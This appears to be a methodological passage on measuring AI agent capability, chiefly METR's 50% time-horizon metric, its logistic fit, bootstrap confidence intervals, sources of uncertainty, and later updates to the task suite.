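In *When Should an Agent Refresh?*, Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026) report both average success and success on all four attempts for simulated customer-service tasks. They used reinforcement learning to train a small controller that decides how often a language model reselects the earlier text it attends to. On airline tasks, the controller raised average success from 42.5% to 46.5%, or eight more successes in 200 attempts (four at each of 50 tasks). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that small benchmarks limit precision and that they report only one deployed policy per setting.

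### METR's time horizons

A pass rate depends on how many easy and hard tasks the benchmark contains. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which its expected success rate is 50%. It does not measure how long the model can work on its own.

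METR (2026) fits a curve for each model to pass-or-fail results on about 230 tasks, mostly in software:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human working time, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. Each task's weight is 1 divided by the square root of its family's size, so tasks in larger families count for less.

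METR computes an interval by drawing families with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refitting the curve each time. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty from task sampling and accounts for the grouping of tasks into families. As with the two-level Atari bootstrap, resampling at every level makes the interval somewhat too wide.

Repeated attempts at the same task add little precision here. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six attempts per task and reports that, on tasks close to its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success on the mixed third was 50%, making six attempts per task instead of one would reduce the variance of its average success rate by only 28%. Adding 38% more tasks,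 with one attempt each, would do the same.

The intervals around estimated time horizons are wide. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

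Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. Tasks that a model solves about half the time provide the most information about its horizon, and the set contained few of these for the strongest models. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set.

METR runs a separate bootstrap for each model, so the intervals don't account for the models having attempted the same tasks. A comparison of two models should use the same resampled task families and tasks for both, with a confidence interval for the ratio of their time horizons.

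The intervals also leave out uncertainty about the shape of the curve. METR tested the effect of the curve's shape by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. The model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, because its few failures on very short tasks had made the fitted curve shallower and so raised the horizon. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, though most of the alternative estimates stayed within the published intervals.

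Human working times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including this uncertainty widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

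Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

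In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none useful.

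Longer tasks should make it easier to measure the strongest models, but they also change the population of tasks that the horizon describes. METR (2026) wrote that enlarging the suite in January had highlighted how important it is to define the distribution of tasks. Resampling task families can account for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but it can't determine how much open-ended work the suite should contain.
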